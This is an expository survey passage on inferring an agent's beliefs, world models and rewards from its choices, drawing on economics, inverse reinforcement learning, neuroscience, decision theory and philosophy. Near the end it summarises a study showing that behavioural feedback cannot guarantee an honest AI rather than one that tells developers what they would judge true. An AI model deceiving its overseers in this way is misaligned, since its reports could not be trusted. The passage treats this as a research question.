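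Rust showed in 1994 that such choices generally don't identify the rewards. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that to identify them, an economist who knows the transition probabilities must also fix the discount factor γ, the distribution of the shocks, and the current and future value of one reference action. Exactly one reward function then fits the choices, but fixing these quantities differently would give other reward functions that fit equally well. For example, a model with γ = 0, in which people ignore the future, can fit the same choices as a model in which they plan ahead. Many economists set the reward for the reference action to zero in every state.

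### Rational expectations

Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's beliefs are correct, so P̂ = P. This assumption, which economists call rational expectations, lets them estimate beliefs by counting transitions. If 30% of people who leave a job find another within a year, then under this assumption anyone thinking of leaving expects a 30% chance of doing the same.

People might learn the true probabilities by watching others in the same position. Magnac and Thesmar note that this works only if the hidden shocks don't affect the transitions. Otherwise, those who took an action might have had different prospects from those still considering it. In *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2018) add that it can also fail if the environment changes between generations.

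If the assumption of rational expectations is false, the error in the beliefs ends up in the estimated rewards. Suppose that starting work right away is worth 0 to a student, and that college leads to a job worth either 10 or 0 (with γ = 0.9). Half of students choose college, so its Q-value must also be 0. If 60% of graduates get the good job, an economist who assumes rational expectations will conclude that the immediate reward for attending college is −0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = −5.4. But if students believe that the chance is only 40%, the reward is really −3.6. Telling students the true odds would then raise the Q-value of college to 1.8 and the share of students choosing it to 86%, while the economist would predict no effect.

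Surveys can measure beliefs directly, and they often reveal errors. An and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people's estimates of their chances of survival differed substantially from official statistics. These errors led young people to save 30% too little.

### Recovering beliefs from choices that change over time

Where no survey exists, An and colleagues recover beliefs from the way choices change as a known final date approaches. A woman who will retire at 60 has fewer years left to benefit from a higher income at 59 than at 50, so she may choose differently even if her rewards and beliefs stay the same. The log odds of choosing action a over action b in year t are

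r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ Σ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,b)] V_{t+1}(s′).

Subtracting the previous year's log odds removes the rewards and leaves a difference that depends only on the beliefs and on how the values changed. Each year therefore works like a new task in the earlier results, with the same kernel and a new test function. The observer doesn't know these test functions, because the values depend on the same unknown beliefs. An and colleagues eliminate them by using the Bellman equation to link one year's values to the next.

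With n states, the method generally needs choice data for 2n consecutive periods. The observer must know the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the subject's beliefs about one action in one state. If the observer knows the subject's beliefs about that action in every state, n+1 periods are enough. Without a final date, choices don't change over time, so the method needs another state variable instead. The subject must predict this variable correctly, and it must affect the subject's rewards linearly.

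An and colleagues applied the method to 1,767 American women aged 39 to 60, who decided each year whether to work. They divided household income into three levels, with boundaries at $17,000 and $150,000, so they needed at least six years of data per woman. They assumed that working women in high-income households had correct beliefs about next year's income. The table shows the results for women who were not working.

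| Household income now | Estimated belief that it will stay at this level next year | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 75% |
| Medium | 56% | 92% |
| High | 25% | 76% |

According to these estimates, the women expected far more change than occurred. Those with low incomes were too optimistic and those with high incomes too pessimistic.

The method may exaggerate these errors, however. In one of An and colleagues' simulations, people correctly believed that they had an 87% chance of staying in the middle state after one of the actions. With 2,500 simulated people and six periods, the average estimate of this belief was 57%. It rose to 78% when the researchers fixed all the beliefs about the other action. The real women had longer records, which should help, but their choices contained little information about their beliefs. In the fitted model, the share of medium-income women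 who work rises only from 63.0% at age 55 to 63.9% at 60. Replacing the estimated beliefs with correct ones would change the predicted share of 55-year-olds who work by less than four percentage points at every income level.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that allows beliefs to differ from the real probabilities. The method constructs confidence sets for quantities that the data don't fully determine, giving a range of values instead of a single answer.

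Firms also have beliefs about their competitors, whose decisions are part of the dynamics each firm faces. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study that found that Burger King's beliefs were significantly biased. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effects of competition too small.

### Estimating a subject's internal model

Machine-learning researchers often have more control over the task, so they can hold different things fixed. Herman and colleagues start with three unknowns: the reward function, the real kernel and the kernel the agent believes in. They look for the combination that makes the recorded actions and transitions most likely. In their experiment, though, they again assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent knows the real dynamics, and use this assumption to learn about the environment. If an expert avoids a path, they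 can infer that the path is risky even if the records contain no attempt to take it.

They tested this on simulated journeys across a satellite image divided into squares. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in forest. The reward had two unknown weights, one for the square's brightness and one for the goal. All forest squares shared the same dynamics, as did all open ones, which left 45 transition parameters to estimate. The joint method estimated the dynamics more accurately than counting transitions did, especially with few recorded journeys.

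*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that the rewards and the real dynamics are known and estimates only the beliefs about the dynamics. Its method adjusts a candidate model of those beliefs, P̂, together with a set of soft Q-values. It penalizes Q-values that make the observed actions unlikely or that violate the Bellman equation under P̂.

With only one task, the method might infer that the user expects to reach the target in a single step from anywhere. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with the same dynamics. They can also assume that the user has only mixed up the controls, so that the outcome the user expects from each action is the actual outcome of some action. In one simulation with 49 tasks, a user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia. The method correctly inferred that the user expected the controls to set the point's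 velocity, when they actually set its acceleration.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person made five recorded attempts at each of nine landing sites. The researchers compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to see which best explained the players' actions. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A computer assistant used this estimate to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose actions that would take them there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

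This shows that the estimated model was useful, but not that the players believed it. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts too slowly might also play as if the game were slower. The assistant reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could help such a player too. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might similarly know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort.

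Neuroscientists face a further difficulty because an animal often can't observe the full state. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) assumes the animal makes the best decisions it can from limited observations and possibly false assumptions. For example, an animal looking for food may be wrong about how quickly food returns to a place it has emptied. The method estimates both the dynamics the animal assumes and its rewards and costs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the method to continuous movements. It first trains agents to act optimally under many settings of the task's parameters, then finds the settings that best explain the observed behavior. It recovered the known internal models of simulated agents, but its estimates can't be checked this way for real animals, whose internal models are unknown.

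The methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed:

| Method | Rewards | Beliefs about dynamics | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnac and Thesmar | Estimated, except for one reference action | Set equal to the real dynamics | Known discount and shock distribution |
| An and colleagues | Estimated, except for one reference action | Estimated, except for one action in one state | Same rewards and beliefs in every period |
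| Herman and colleagues | Estimated (two weights) | Set equal to the real dynamics, which are also estimated | Same dynamics on all squares of one type |
| Reddy and colleagues | Known | Estimated | Several tasks; 100 candidate models in the human study |
| Inverse rational control | Estimated | Estimated | A family of models with adjustable parameters |

Reddy and colleagues also tested inference without fixing the rewards in advance. In a simulated grid, estimating rewards and beliefs together recovered the rewards much less accurately than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

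### Revaluation experiments

Psychologists often ask the simpler question of whether a subject's choices depend on any knowledge of where actions lead. In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal learns to press two levers that deliver different foods. The experimenter then makes one food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and lets the animal choose between the levers without delivering any food. An animal that knows which lever produces which food should avoid the lever for the unattractive food. An animal that has stored only a value for each lever has no reason to change its choice, because it hasn't yet had a bad experience after pressing either one.

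*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) summarizes findings that animals' choices are initially sensitive to devaluation but may stop being so after long training. Sensitivity shows that the animal links an action to a particular outcome, but not how likely the animal thinks that outcome is or whether it can predict longer chains of events.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) compared changes in rewards with changes in transitions. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind. People first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. Suppose that pictures 1, 3 and 5 lead to a reward of 10, and pictures 2, 4 and 6 to a reward of 1. The next phase starts from the middle pictures, 3 and 4, and makes one of two changes:

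- **Reward revaluation.** The sequences stay the same, but picture 5 now brings 1 and picture 6 brings 10.
- **Transition revaluation.** The rewards stay the same, but picture 3 now leads to 6 and picture 4 to 5.

People then choose between pictures 1 and 2, which they haven't seen since the change. Picture 2 is now the better choice in both cases. An agent with only a table of values for the starting pictures would still choose picture 1, while an agent that plans with an up-to-date kernel would switch after either change.

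An agent can also be partly flexible if it stores a successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines this as a table M, where M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′).

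With γ = 0.9, M(1,5) is 0.9² = 0.81, so picture 1 is worth 8.1 and, by the same calculation, picture 2 is worth 0.81. If the rewards change, the agent can put the new ones into the formula, which immediately reverses the two values. If the transitions change, the agent updates its predictions for pictures 3 and 4 but still predicts that picture 1 leads to picture 5, so it keeps choosing picture 1 until it has seen the new sequence from the beginning.

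Momennejad and colleagues found this pattern in people, who adapted more easily to changed rewards than to changed transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people also had difficulty when the change required a different policy.

A successor representation M contains knowledge about the dynamics. If M is complete and up to date, it determines the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, which are (I − M⁻¹)/γ in matrix form. It doesn't show where actions outside that policy would lead.

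A planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards could produce a similar pattern. Suppose each new experience moves its estimate of a reward 90% of the way to the new value, but its estimate of a transition probability 30% of the way. After seeing each changed path once, it would switch to picture 2 if the rewards had changed. If the transitions had changed, its estimate of the probability that picture 3 leads to picture 5 would still be 0.7, so it would stay with picture 1 until it had seen each path twice. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a task of this kind, simulates a planner with these two learning rates alongside agents with successor representations. A failure to adapt right after a transition change therefore doesn't prove that a person lacks a model of the transitions.

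### The two-step task

Revaluation experiments yield only a few informative choices per subject, whereas the two-step task yields hundreds by making small changes on every trial. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it, the subject first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while option B does the opposite. The subject then makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

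Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose a subject chooses A, lands in state *b* and wins. A simple model-free agent becomes more likely to choose A again because a reward followed A, while a planner becomes more likely to choose B because B usually leads to state *b*. Researchers therefore look at how often a subject repeats a choice after each combination of transition and outcome.

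Planning doesn't increase reward in this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. This could be a problem in animal studies, since animals may abandon a demanding strategy that brings no extra reward. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version with clearer differences between the options. Common transitions occur 80% of the time, and there is no choice at the second step. One second-step state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 59.4%.

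But the new version also made it easier to mistake model-free agents for planners, because a statistical artifact made even model-free agents seem to respond to the type of transition. When an agent strongly preferred one option, that option was usually the correct one, and correct choices lead more often to wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones. The agent tended to repeat its choice after these trials because it already preferred that option. Akam and colleagues removed the artifact by including in the analysis whether each choice was correct.

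This correction doesn't work for a model-free agent that uses the last trial as a cue. The agent keeps separate Q-values for four situations, defined by where the last trial ended and whether it was a win. It learns to choose A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and B after a win in *b* or a loss in *a*. It therefore responds to the last trial as a planner would, but without using a model of where A and B lead. The two can still be told apart because earlier trials also affect a planner's choices, but not this agent's.

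Another agent in the simulations is harder to detect. It uses all past trials to estimate which state currently pays off more, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if that state is *a* and B if it is *b*. It won about as often as the planner, and the usual analyses gave very similar results for both. Akam and colleagues could distinguish them only by fitting a model of each agent to the full record of choices and comparing how well the models fit.

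Such strategies are most plausible in animals after long training. They are less of a concern for people in the original version, where the cues are weaker. People in many of these studies also hear in advance how the transitions work. Their choices can then show that they use this information, but not that they could have learned it from experience. The pattern of choices also does not reveal the exact probabilities a subject believes. A planner who thinks common transitions occur 60% of the time shows a weaker version of the same pattern as one who thinks 90%, but more random choices would also weaken the pattern.

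*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reverses the task's transitions, so that A usually leads to *b* and B to *a*. After a reversal, an agent that wins in *a* should choose B instead of A, so a fixed rule based on where the wins occur no longer works. The agent could still follow a more complicated rule that changes with each reversal, but it would then have to track where each option currently leads, which is knowledge of the dynamics.

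## Whether fitting behavior shows that an agent knows the dynamics

A researcher who recovers a transition kernel from an agent's choices might say that the agent knows how its environment works. That claim could mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent's policy carries information about the dynamics. | A method that recovers the kernel from the policy |
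| Something inside the agent represents the dynamics and guides its actions. | Measurements of its internal activity, and edits that change its behavior in the expected way |
| The best description of the agent is that it believes the dynamics are a certain way. | Beliefs and goals that explain its choices better than other descriptions do |

The theorems about many tasks support only the claim about information. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses this model, for example to plan. They add that they can't make "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows about its environment". When they say that a capable agent must have learned a world model, they mean that anyone who has the policy can calculate the model from it.

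A table of a town's sunrise and sunset times contains enough information to calculate the town's latitude, but no entry stands for the latitude, and people can plan their day with the table without knowing what latitude is. An agent could likewise store a list of its answers to either-or goals. An observer could estimate every transition probability from the list, even though the agent only looks up answers. The information in the list most likely came from training in the environment, but the agent need not have anything that predicts the next state.

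Nayebi presents similar theorems as results about the internal structure that capable agents need. The proof for the transition kernel again recovers probabilities from choices, but the result about memory does concern the agent's internal state. If an agent has to bet differently after two histories that end in the same observation, its internal state must differ after them. This shows that the agent distinguishes the histories, but not how it does so or whether it stores probabilities. Experiments like those on Sokoban agents, in which editing a network's planned route changed the route the agent took, give stronger evidence of internal representation.

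### Savage's theorem and state-dependent utility

Decision theorists were trying to infer beliefs from choices long before reinforcement learning existed. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose preferences are consistent in certain ways choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. In his theory, a "state" is a way the world might turn out, and an "act" gives a payoff in each state. If p(s) is the person's probability for state s, and u_s(x) is the utility of payoff x in that state, the expected utility of an act f is

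Σ p(s) u_s(f(s)).

Savage's probabilities are unique only on the assumption that utility doesn't vary with the state. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows what happens without it. If p gives every state a positive probability, one can replace it with any other p′ that does so too, and rescale the utilities:

u′_s(x) = [p(s)/p′(s)] × u_s(x).

Since p′(s) × u′_s(x) equals p(s) × u_s(x), every act keeps its expected utility. Even someone who observed all of the person's preferences between acts couldn't tell p from p′.

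Tsakas illustrates this with a woman whose husband has a disease that has left him paralyzed. He may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think that he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she might value money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Assuming that she is risk-neutral, many pairs of beliefs and utilities fit equally well:

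| Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he doesn't | Probability of recovery that fits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 10% |

Each row fits all her choices between bets on his recovery, not just this one. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised a similar problem in letters to Savage, who admitted it was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

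Savage's axioms require preferences between payoffs to be the same in every state, which an observer can test. The woman passes because she prefers more money to less and is risk-neutral whether or not her husband recovers. Her preferences therefore fit a utility function that doesn't vary with the state, but they also fit others that do. Inferring a probability of 90% from her bets requires assuming that her utility doesn't vary with the state, and no choice between bets could test that assumption.

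Tsakas proposes avoiding the problem by asking the agent about something in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband takes part in a drug trial, and she knows he had a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his state of health is settled, she doesn't care which he got, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Her bets about whether he got the placebo then reveal her beliefs about it, as long as she bets separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he doesn't.

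Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he got a placebo at 25% if he recovered and at 56.25% if he didn't. Her overall probability that he recovers, x, must satisfy 0.25x + 0.5625(1−x) = 0.5, so x = 0.2. Her probability that he recovers with a placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 10%, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method works only if she thinks the drug makes some difference. It still relies on an assumption about her utility, but one that is easier to defend.

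### The same ambiguity over many steps

An observer who doesn't know an agent's reward function faces Savage's problem at every step. The construction that offsets a change in the kernel with a change in the reward is a version of his rescaling, with the next state as the outcome and r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) as its utility. For any kernel P′ that gives positive probability to every transition possible under P, define

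r′(s,a,s′) = [P(s′|s,a)/P′(s′|s,a)] × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − γV(s′).

Each next state then contributes the same amount to the Q-value under P′ and r′ as under P and r. The old Q-values therefore satisfy the new Bellman equation, so they are optimal in the new environment no matter how far ahead the agent plans.

The earlier action with a Q-value of 8.1 leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 5 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. An observer could instead suppose that the agent believes the two states are equally likely, but expects a bonus of 5.4 for reaching the better one and a penalty of 2.7 for reaching the worse one. The Q-value is then 0.5 × (5.4 + 9) + 0.5 × (−2.7 + 4.5), which is again 8.1.

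Savage's rescaling preserves preferences between all acts at once, but r′ depends on V, so each task needs its own compensating reward. An observer who knows the rewards can rule out all of these alternatives. In the theorems that recover dynamics from several tasks, known rewards play the same role as state-independent utility in Savage's theorem.

The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues involve no rewards, but the inference still assumes that the agent cares only about achieving the goal, not about which alternative it achieves. Suppose an agent values success with "more than k" twice as much as success with "at most k". It will bet on "more than k" whenever that has a chance above 1/3. With 25 attempts and a true probability of 0.5, it switches at k = 14 instead of 12 or 13, so the observer's estimate is 0.56. With 2,500 attempts the error is only about 0.004, because a smaller share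 of the thresholds give close odds. Repetition therefore weakens Savage's problem, as long as one outcome isn't vastly more valuable to the agent than the other, but it can't help in the case of the woman's husband, who will recover at most once.

### Beliefs about causes

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves a theorem like Savage's for beliefs about cause and effect. It describes the world with variables and equations that link them. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. An action sets one or more of the variables that the equations would otherwise determine, and it may be conditional, as in "if inflation is high, raise the interest rate".

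Halpern and Piermont infer an agent's causal beliefs from indifference. Suppose a central banker is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising it while also fixing unemployment at 5%. The natural explanation is that the banker expects unemployment to be 5% after the raise anyway. Halpern and Piermont give five axioms for such preferences, including that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing and that causation is never circular. Preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they rank actions by expected utility under some causal model, with some probabilities for the variables determined outside the model.

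The causal model is unique exactly when, after each intervention, each other variable has only one value at which fixing it would leave the decision-maker indifferent. This condition fails if the banker doesn't care about unemployment, because the banker would then be indifferent to fixing it at any value.

Even a unique causal model doesn't make the probabilities unique. Utility in this theory can depend on the outside variables, which no action can change, so Savage's rescaling still works for them. Suppose an outside variable records whether a patient's body responds to a drug. A doctor's preferences might reveal that the doctor expects the drug to cure everyone who responds and nobody else, but not what share of patients the doctor expects to respond. All chance in these models comes from the outside variables, so the theorem doesn't determine the probabilities that a transition kernel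 adds to the equations. It also covers only single decisions by someone who has no doubts about the equations.

### Fitting beliefs to a random policy

Richens and colleagues object that theorems of this kind show nothing about what an agent has learned. An observer may be able to fit a world model and a utility function to an agent that picks its actions at random, even though such an agent doesn't need a world model.

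The objection is clearly right if the observer sees only a policy, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal under every kernel. Savage's theorem and Halpern and Piermont's theorem start from more information, namely the agent's preferences between all pairs of actions. An agent that flipped a coin for each pair would soon contradict itself. With three options, there is a one in four chance that it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. The observer could avoid the contradiction by treating the coin flips as indifference. But a constant utility function fits indifference with any probabilities and any causal model, so the observer could not attribute any particular beliefs to the agent.

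The axioms therefore exclude much random behavior, but they allow agents that are consistent and wrong, which is the more serious part of the objection. A person who consistently overestimates the risk of flying can satisfy Savage's axioms as well as an actuary does.

Richens and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent is competent in the real environment. They also describe a variant that assumes the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, though not necessarily a perfect planner. The same procedure then recovers that subjective model, with the same bound on the error. It requires only the agent's preferred action for each goal, whereas Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all possible acts. However, this variant assumes that the agent has a world model instead of proving it.

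The earlier agent that bet as if a probability were 0.8, when it was 0.5, shows how much this choice matters. The procedure returns 0.8 either way. That is a badly wrong estimate of the environment, but it may be exactly what the agent believes.

### Predicting behavior in a changed environment

A correct description of an agent's beliefs should help predict what it will do when its environment changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate the limits of such predictions. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its possible decisions in the environment where researchers observe it. The researchers see those effects too, so they start with the kind of knowledge that the earlier theorems were meant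 to recover.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. The AI and the researchers can't observe a patient's type, only the patient's blood pressure and whether the treatment works. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two causal models the AI might have, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

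| Patient type | Blood pressure without second drug | A alone | B alone | A with second drug, model 1 | B with second drug, model 1 | A with second drug, model 2 | B with second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | poor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | poor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
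| Success rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Without the second drug, the two models make the same predictions for every patient, and an AI with either model chooses B. With the second drug, an AI with model 1 still chooses B, but an AI with model 2 chooses A. The models differ only in their predictions for patients of types 2, 3 and 5. Those patients never had good blood pressure in the original environment, so no observation could show how they would respond to treatment if their blood pressure were good.

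The range of possible models is still limited. For the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, the second drug changes nothing, so B works for all of them and A for half. The other 60% might all recover, or none of them might. The success rate with the second drug is therefore between 20% and 80% for A, and between 40% and 100% for B. Researchers can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case, so they can't rule out either one here.

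Bellot and colleagues prove that this comparison is the best anyone can do from such data. If the AI observes nothing about a patient before deciding, researchers can rule out A exactly when

g_B > g_A + (1 − h_A).

Here g_A is the share of patients who have good blood pressure without the second drug and recover when they receive A, and g_B is the same share for B. The term h_A is the share who have good blood pressure without the second drug when they receive A, whether or not they recover. In the example, g_B is 0.4 and the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. If more than two-thirds of patients had good blood pressure without the second drug, and they recovered at the same rates as in the example, the condition would hold and the AI would certainly choose B. So predictions are more reliable when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

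Observing a grounded agent in several environments narrows the range further, but other changes to the assumptions widen it. If the AI's predictions may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance), the worst case for B falls from 40 to 55 percentage points below A. If the AI learns that something will affect blood pressure but not how, researchers can't rule out any decision, whatever they have observed. The same is true if the AI pursues a goal of its own whose relation to the measured outcome is unknown.

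### Competence in many environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from an agent that performs well in many changed environments. The agent is told what has changed and must choose well without further training. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on these patients, so must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

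It can be proved that if an agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain kind, an observer who knows its utility function can work out from its choices how all the variables that affect its utility cause one another, and with what probabilities. The changes include setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting it by some amount, and choosing at random between such changes. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the optimum by at most δ, the recovered model is approximate. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, a causal model is enough for an agent to choose well after such changes.

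The proof relies on finding random mixtures of changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the medical AI knows that each patient takes the second drug with probability q, but not which patients take it. Under model 1, B is always better than A. Under model 2, B is better by 20 percentage points for patients without the drug and worse by 40 for patients with it, so the AI switches to A when q passes 1/3. One series of choices, made as q increases, is therefore enough to distinguish the two models.

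The theorem has exceptions of measure zero. Richens and Everitt mention a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to respond to such a variable, just as the agent in the three-state example had no reason to care about t.

The result also differs from the theorems about goals in what it recovers. Suppose an environment's state includes the air pressure and a barometer's reading. An agent that knows the transition kernel can predict both and plan for any goal. But the kernel doesn't always show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and the agent needs to know this if someone glues the barometer's needle in place. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

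Few agents have shown competence over such a large set of changes. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't influence the rest of the environment, such as diagnoses and predictions, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others. Like the theorems about goals, it shows what an observer could calculate from the agent's choices, not how the agent makes them.

### The case for an interpretivist view

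Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to look for a further fact about what the agent "really" believes. On the view associated with Daniel Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs and goals explain well. Bellot and colleagues borrow a standard example, a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. They use causal models in the same spirit, to keep track of an agent's behavior without making claims about its internal workings.

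On this view, if two kernels both explain everything an agent does and would do, a hidden belief in one of them would explain nothing more. The ambiguities in the earlier results therefore aren't gaps in the observer's knowledge. An agent that had learned only the Q-table for the first task in the three-state example, and could do nothing else, would have no definite belief about t. Some early decision theorists took a similar view of Savage's problem. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), they treated state-independent utility as a convenient and harmless normalization, because every rescaled pair predicts the same choices.

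Work on the "good regulator theorem" gives the view a mathematical form. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that ...". As Richens and colleagues point out, their proof establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and even a policy that always takes the same action is deterministic. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different result for deterministic systems. Whenever an agent keeps itself or its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs that it updates consistently.

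For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with it while regulation succeeds. That list is the agent's "belief" about which state the environment might be in. When the agent acts and receives a sensor signal, its internal state changes, and the new list always includes every environment state that the old list and the signal leave open.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also stress that the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how to interpret its states, so different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are still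 real features of the system.

According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretivists usually attribute beliefs and desires to a system only if doing so explains its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. A doorstop fails this test, so interpretivists don't have to accept that it has beliefs. An agent that flips coins also fails, but more capable systems may pass. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that describing such systems only in terms of low-level algorithms would miss their abilities as agents, and that the usefulness of describing them as agents is good evidence that they are agents.

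### The case against it

People often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. Tsakas gives the example of an investor who asks a real estate expert about future house prices. The investor wants the expert's probabilities for their own decision, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. If 90% and 10% fit the expert's bets equally well, given suitable utilities, it matters a great deal to the investor which one the expert believes. It matters in the same way to anyone who hopes to learn about an environment from a capable agent.

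Asking the agent directly may not help, because its answers are behavior too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers measure rainfall but not sunshine, so they can check only its answers about rainfall. An honest agent that reports its best guess about everything could receive the same feedback throughout training as an agent that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

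Their framework represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model that may differ from what the agent reports, so it assumes there is a fact about what the agent believes, which the agent can report honestly or dishonestly. An interpretivist could accept the theorem but would look for the difference between the two agents in their other behavior, such as whether they take an umbrella.

According to *AI Wellbeing*, representationalists think that beliefs consist of internal states that play the right role. They would say that an agent that plans with t = 0 and one that plans with t = 1/2 have different beliefs, even though they act identically in the first task. Interpretivists can agree in this case, because they count what an agent would do as well as what it has done, and the two agents would act differently if they kept their models for the third task.

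The two views disagree about an agent that matches a planner in every possible situation but only looks up its answers in a table. Such an agent is conceivable, but the table would have to be enormous if the agent also had to cope with changes in the environment. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 100^400 deterministic environments, or 1 followed by 800 zeros, and the table would need an entry for each one in which the right actions might differ. An agent of realistic size that acted well in any of them, given only a description of what had changed, would have to work out its actions from that description. Acting well in enough environments is therefore evidence about an agent's internal workings, although it does not show how the agent works out its actions.
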